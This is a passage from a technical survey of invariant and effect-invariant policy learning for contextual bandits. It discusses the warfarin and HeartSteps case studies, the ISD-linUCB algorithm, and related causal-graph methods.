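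One can also use the same test to look for causes of the reward. As in invariant causal prediction, one keeps only the variables that appear in every accepted set. If an invariant set exists and the test is run at the 5% level, the probability that all of these variables affect the reward, directly or through other variables, is at least 95% in the limit of large samples. Unlike the original method, this version allows for hidden variables and for data logged under another policy.

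On the warfarin records the search returned the empty set, which can happen when variables are strongly correlated and can substitute for one another. Still, every accepted set contained race, the gene VKORC1 or both, so at least one of the two should affect the reward. VKORC1 is the more natural candidate, since warfarin works by blocking the enzyme that this gene encodes. Race was also the variable that Peters and his coauthors had used to define the environments.

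They then altered the data to create a shift that would matter. They hid the two genetic factors and added an artificial variable, a prediction of the optimal dose from those factors whose strength differed between clusters. The logging policy now used this variable as well as body mass index. The design follows the theory closely, with the genes as U and the artificial variable as X1. Saengkyongam and colleagues later used a similar mix of real and simulated mobile health data.

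Here the invariant method obtained higher rewards than both competing methods in most clusters, and nearly matched an oracle, a version told which variable to exclude. The exception was cluster 3. When trained on the other three clusters, the method failed to exclude the artificial variable, possibly because the variable's relation to the reward differed too little between them for the test to detect. A hospital in cluster 3 would have received a policy that relied on this unstable variable, and no one could have seen the problem from the training records.

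In both versions of the study, the method kept the 20 sets with the largest p-values, whereas the algorithm accepts or rejects sets at a fixed significance level. From those 20, it chose the three with the highest estimated reward. The method would therefore produce a policy even if no set were truly invariant, which is a real possibility here because variants of VKORC1, like those of CYP2C9, are more common on some continents than on others.

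The theory treats a set as either invariant or not, so using the p-value to measure degrees of invariance departs from it, but the altered data give this use some support. Peters and his coauthors grouped the sets by how well they did in training. Within each group, sets with larger p-values tended to yield higher rewards in the cluster left out. The relationship was strongest for cluster 4, where the invariant method also had its largest lead.

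## From 2023 to 2026: a weaker condition, online learning and work by other groups

The method in *Invariant Policy Learning* cannot produce a policy if the environment affects the reward directly, because no set of context variables is then invariant. This could easily happen in practice. For example, patients at a hospital with better nursing may recover faster whatever dose they take, and the recorded variables may not explain why. But better nursing may not affect which dose is best, so a statistician who only wants to choose doses can tolerate this kind of difference.

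Saengkyongam and colleagues turned this idea into a weaker condition in a 2024 paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The team included Predrag Klasnja and Susan Murphy, two of the researchers behind the mobile health trial that the paper uses as its case study.

### Effect-invariance

The *effect* of an action a is the extra reward it brings, on average, compared with a baseline action a₀ for patients with the same values of the variables in S. In environment e it is

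τ_e(x, a) = E_e[ R given X_S = x, under action a ] − E_e[ R given X_S = x, under action a₀ ].

The set S is *effect-invariant* if this function is the same in every environment. Any action can serve as the baseline. An equivalent condition is that the expected reward splits into two parts,

E_e[ R given X_S = x, under action a ] = ψ(x, a) + ν(x, e),

where ψ depends on the action but not on the environment, and ν depends on the environment but not on the action. A policy that uses only S can ignore ν when it compares actions. Every invariant set is also effect-invariant, but many effect-invariant sets are not invariant.

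The example mentioned earlier, in which treatment always adds 1 + x to the reward, has two environments, e = 1 and e = −1, and two actions, treatment (A = 1) and no treatment (A = 0):

- U := noise
- X := eU + noise
- R := A(1 + X) + X + 2e + U + noise

At x = 1, an untreated patient has an expected reward of 3.5 in the first environment and −1.5 in the second, and treatment adds 2 in both. The best policy in every environment is to treat patients with x above −1. Saengkyongam and colleagues tested a sample from this model and obtained p = 0.01 for full invariance, their name for the older condition, and p = 0.64 for effect-invariance.

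Simple pooling would also find the right policy here, since X is the only context variable and its effect is stable. Effect-invariance becomes useful when the context also includes unstable variables that a policy should leave out.

The paper gives one situation in which an effect-invariant set must exist. Suppose the reward is a sum f + g, where only f involves the action and only g may change with the environment. The recorded variables in f form an effect-invariant set if the hidden variables in f are independent of them and have the same distribution in every environment. Hidden variables that appear only in g can vary freely.

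Warfarin does not fit this description. The CYP2C9 variants change which dose is best, so they belong in f, but their distribution varies from place to place. Effect-invariance allows for hospitals where patients do better or worse overall, but in general not for hospitals where patients respond differently to the same dose for unrecorded reasons.

### What the weaker condition guarantees

In the new theory, the statistician has the logged data and the contexts of some patients in the new environment, but not their rewards. For each effect-invariant set, the method learns the policy that chooses the action with the largest effect. It then selects the set whose policy has the largest predicted average gain for the new patients.

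This last step removes a difficulty in the 2021 theory by using the contexts of a new hospital's patients to determine which of two invariant sets would be better there. The training data alone were not always enough to determine this.

The main result is Theorem 10 in the preprint and Theorem 9 in the journal version. It assumes that an effect-invariant set exists and that every set that is effect-invariant in the training environments remains so in the new one. Its two parts parallel those of the 2021 theorem:

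(i) In the new environment, the selected policy earns at least as much as the best fixed action.

(ii) Under a further condition, no policy has a better worst case.

Part (ii) measures the worst case differently from the 2021 theory. It considers only environments with the same distribution of contexts as the new environment, and it subtracts the reward of always choosing the baseline action. Without the subtraction, an environment could be the worst just because its ν is low, and no policy can change ν.

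The further condition is that in at least one of these environments, some effect-invariant set is as useful for choosing actions as the full set of context variables. No policy can beat the selected one in that environment. The selected policy has the same gain over the baseline in all the environments being compared, so this is also its worst-case gain.

The proof therefore requires the size of the effect to be stable. Saengkyongam and colleagues point out that having the same best action everywhere is not enough for their guarantees. That weaker condition is close to what Sonar and colleagues had proposed in 2020.

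The theory does not need a causal graph. It requires only that the context comes before the action and the action before the reward.

If the new hospital has recorded a few rewards as well as contexts, it can also use the unstable variables. The paper sketches an extension for this case, called *few-shot* learning. It estimates each action's effect in the new environment from all the variables, but forces the estimate to agree, on average, with the stable effect from the training data.

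### Two tests

Both tests, which the paper describes for two actions, check whether the effect of an action differs between environments. The first, a Wald test, assumes that the effect is a linear function of the variables in S. It fits a regression in which this function can differ between environments, and rejects S if the differences are too large to attribute to chance.

A simple regression could give wrong answers if the part of the reward that does not depend on the action were modelled incorrectly. The test avoids this by reweighting the records as if a policy using only S had chosen the actions, and by subtracting from each action its probability under that policy. It uses the whole log, whereas the 2021 test needed a smaller resample.

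The Wald test can also detect the difference that the 2021 test misses in the worked example. The effect of choosing action 0 instead of action 1 is 2X2 + X1 at γ = 1 and 2X2 − X1 at γ = −1, and the Wald test compares these coefficients.

The second test allows nonlinear effects. It uses half the data to fit a model m(x, a) of the expected reward and a model of the logging policy. For each record in the other half, it then computes an estimate of the effect of treatment,

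m(x, 1) − m(x, 0) + A · (R − m(x, 1)) / π₀(1 | x) − (1 − A) · (R − m(x, 0)) / π₀(0 | x).

Suppose the model predicts a reward of 5 with treatment and 3 without, and the logging policy treated such patients a quarter of the time. A treated patient with a reward of 6 gets the estimate 2 + 1/0.25 = 6. Single estimates are very noisy, but their average is correct if either of the two models is correct, which is why statisticians call the method *doubly robust*. The test checks whether the average estimate, given the variables in S, depends on the environment.

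Saengkyongam and colleagues tried both tests on simulated data with three context variables, one of which formed the only effect-invariant set. Both tests wrongly rejected this set about 5% of the time, as intended, except that the Wald test rejected it too often when the true effect was nonlinear. Both rejected the other sets more often as the sample grew from 1,000 to 8,000 records. The Wald test rejected these sets more often than the doubly robust test when its linear model was correct. It lost much of its power when the part of the reward unrelated to the action was nonlinear, but still did slightly better than the doubly robust test.

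### The HeartSteps study

HeartSteps V1 was a trial of a phone app that encourages walking. It ran for 42 days with 37 adults. Up to five times a day, the app decided at random whether to suggest a short walk. The reward was the logarithm of the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. Saengkyongam and colleagues kept the 27 users who had interacted with the app and treated each user as an environment with about 160 decisions.

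They considered four context variables: time of day, location, how often the person used the app, and how much the person's step count at that time of day had varied over the past week. No subset of these passed the test for full invariance, but five passed the Wald test for effect-invariance. The p-values were 0.61 for time of day, 0.53 for step variation, 0.58 for the two together, 0.09 for time of day with location, and 0.08 for all three.

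Every set that included app use had a p-value close to zero. The relationship between app use and the effect of a suggestion therefore seems to differ from person to person, so a policy for new users should not rely on app use. The evidence that the five sets that passed are stable is weaker, because 160 decisions per user may be too few to reveal moderate differences. The analysis also treated successive decisions by the same user as independent, apart from the time of day.

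To test whether effect-invariance leads to better policies, the team left out one user at a time and learned a policy from the other 26. They compared it with a policy that used all four variables and with random choices. The trial had ended, so they simulated the rewards. They fitted a linear model to the left-out user's data, drew 1,000 contexts and errors from that user's records, and used the model to calculate the reward of each action the policy chose.

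The effect-invariant policy did slightly better on average than both alternatives, and it beat the policy with all four variables for 17 of the 27 users. If the two policies were equally good, 17 or more wins would occur about 12% of the time. The paper's test, which also uses the size of each difference, gives p = 0.008, so the gains were probably larger than the losses.

Even this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the test treats the 27 comparisons as independent when any two of the training sets share 25 of their 26 users. The simulated rewards also follow the kind of linear model that the Wald test assumes. A trial in which new users receive suggestions from both policies would be a much better test.

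### Learning while conditions change

In two later HeartSteps trials, a bandit algorithm kept learning as results came in. Saengkyongam and colleagues suggested that an effect-invariant set from one trial could inform the algorithm's starting assumptions in the next, but did not specify how. *Invariance-based dynamic regret minimization* (Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister, 2026) also uses past data to speed up online learning, but with a different method.

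They study linear bandits, in which the expected reward is a weighted sum of p known features of the context and action, with unknown weights that change over time. Existing algorithms adapt by using only recent data, discounting old data, or restarting from time to time. This wastes information if some of the weights have not changed.

This happens in the worked example. Given both context variables, action 0 has expected reward X2 + cX1, where c = γ/(γ² + 1), and action 1 has the negative of that. The weight of X2 is always 1, but c is 0.5 at γ = 1 and −0.3 at γ = −3. An algorithm that forgets has to relearn both weights each time γ changes, although only c has changed.

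Lazzaretto and colleagues assume that the weights at time t are the sum of a fixed part and a changing part, which lie in perpendicular subspaces of dimensions p_inv and p − p_inv. The features in the two subspaces must be uncorrelated, so that ignoring one part does not distort the estimate of the other. The fixed part need not correspond to individual variables. For example, if two weights are 1 + d and 1 − d and only d changes, both weights vary but their sum stays at 2.

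Their algorithm, ISD-linUCB, works as follows:

1. Split the past data into time windows and find directions in which the features are uncorrelated in every window.
2. Classify a direction as fixed if its relation to the reward stays the same over time, and as changing otherwise.
3. Estimate the fixed part of the weights from all the past data.
4. In each new round, subtract the fixed part's contribution from the recent rewards and estimate the changing part from what remains.
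5. Choose the action with the highest reward that is still plausible given the uncertainty in both estimates.

The last step is how such algorithms usually explore. They try an action with an uncertain reward because it might be high.

The measure of success is *dynamic regret*, the total reward lost over T rounds compared with always choosing the action that is best at that moment. The standard algorithm, LinUCB, has regret of order p√T, ignoring logarithms. With T₀ past records and q = p − p_inv changing directions, the bound for ISD-linUCB is of order

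√T · [ q + q · √(T / (λT₀)) · (√p_inv + √max(λ, 1/λ)) ],

where λ is larger the more thoroughly the past actions explored all directions. If T₀ is much larger than T, the second term becomes negligible and q√T remains. No algorithm can improve on this order in general.

With p = 20 and p_inv = 15, the leading term is a quarter of LinUCB's, but reaching that ratio takes a lot of past data. If λ = 1 and one ignores constants, the bracket is about 12.7 with ten times as many past records as new rounds and 7.4 with a hundred times as many, compared with 20 for LinUCB.

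The bound also assumes that the error in the estimated directions shrinks like 1/√T₀, which Lazzaretto and colleagues check only in simulations, and that the algorithm classifies every direction correctly. Mistaking a fixed direction for a changing one only wastes data, but the opposite mistake is worse because the algorithm keeps using an outdated weight.

All the experiments are simulations. In one, the number of features grew from 3 to 10 while only two directions changed. LinUCB's regret rose in proportion to the number of features, while the regret of ISD-linUCB, which was given the correct directions, stayed about the same. In another, with ten features and three changing directions, ISD-linUCB had to estimate the directions. Its regret over 500 rounds was lower than LinUCB's even with only 1,000 past records, and with 8,000 it came closer to the regret of a version that was given the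 directions. The bound may therefore overstate how much past data the method needs.

However, both the theorem and the experiments keep the weights constant during the online phase, so they cover how fast the algorithm learns after a change but not how well it follows weights that keep changing. Lazzaretto and colleagues suggest combining their method with one of the forgetting algorithms to handle continuing changes, but they have not yet tested this combination.

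The goal also differs from that of 2021. An invariant policy is ready before the first patient arrives and is meant to do as well as possible in the worst environment. ISD-linUCB is meant to do well in whatever environment it is used in, and it uses unstable variables once it has learned how they currently relate to the reward. At γ = −3 in the worked example, the policy that uses only X2 gets a reward of 0.80, while a policy with the right weight for X1 gets 1.10. To find that weight, the algorithm needs rewards soon after its decisions, so a hospital that learns treatment results only years later could not use it this way. Some early patients may also receive the worse action while the algorithm is learning.

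### Approaches that start from a causal graph

Other groups have worked on the same problem while assuming more prior knowledge. Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025), in *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms*, also aim for good worst-case performance and learn from logged data. They assume that the analyst knows the direct causes of every variable whose mechanism may change and can bound the strength of each influence. In their example, a hospital knows that high cholesterol causes heart attacks but not exactly how much it raises the risk.

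The limits can be estimated from data, for example by fitting the same linear equations to several cities and taking the smallest and largest value of each coefficient. An optimiser then finds the combination of values within these limits that gives the lowest expected reward, and the method learns the best policy for that case. If the model is right, this policy is optimal for the worst case.

Finding the worst case before choosing the policy makes sense only if the same case is worst for every policy. Avery and colleagues prove that this holds in their setting, assuming that the worst values of all the mechanisms can occur together. It does not hold in the worked example, which falls outside their assumptions because U is hidden. A negative γ harms a policy that treats a high X1 as a sign of high U, and a positive γ harms a policy that treats it as a sign of low U.

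Explicit limits let a policy keep using an influence that varies only a little between cities, provided the assumptions behind those limits hold. As with anchor regression, the guarantee does not apply to a new city outside the limits.

Avery and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and on data from a Michigan experiment that tried several ways of encouraging people to vote. They compared it with methods that guard against every distribution within some distance of the training data, including implausible ones. Its estimates of a policy's worst-case reward were more accurate on both datasets. The policies it learned from the voting data were no better than those of the other methods, and slightly worse at some sample sizes.

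They cite the 2023 version of *Invariant Policy Learning* as an example of bandits that depend only on invariant aspects of the environment. They write that reasoning about uncertainty directly, as their own approach does, lets users add background knowledge. They did not include the invariant method in their experiments, so it is unclear which of the two would do better on the same data.

Park and Lee (2025), in *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, apply Pearl and Bareinboim's theory of moving results between populations to online learning. An action sets one or more variables to the same values for every patient. The learner must know the causal graph and which mechanisms may differ between the old environments and the new one, but the differences can be any size and some variables can be hidden.

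In their example, the expected reward in Houston is 0.6 with a blood-pressure drug and 0.4 without it. In Boston, where an unrecorded factor is more common, the expected reward is 0.3 with the drug and 0.7 without it. (The equations in the paper give the drug a reward of 0 in both cities, but the numbers above are right if the reward depends on blood pressure alone.) Neither invariance nor effect-invariance would help, since the drug's effect is 0.2 in Houston and −0.4 in Boston.

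The causal graph shows which parts of the Houston data are still useful. It marks blood pressure as a variable that may arise differently in Boston, but the mechanism that produces the reward from blood pressure and the other treatment is the same in both cities, so the learner can reuse the Houston data about that mechanism. For other quantities, the old data may give only upper and lower limits on the reward of an action. Park and Lee's algorithm uses these limits to avoid trying actions that cannot be the best. They prove that its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round tends to zero. Their bound on the regret depends on how informative the old data are.
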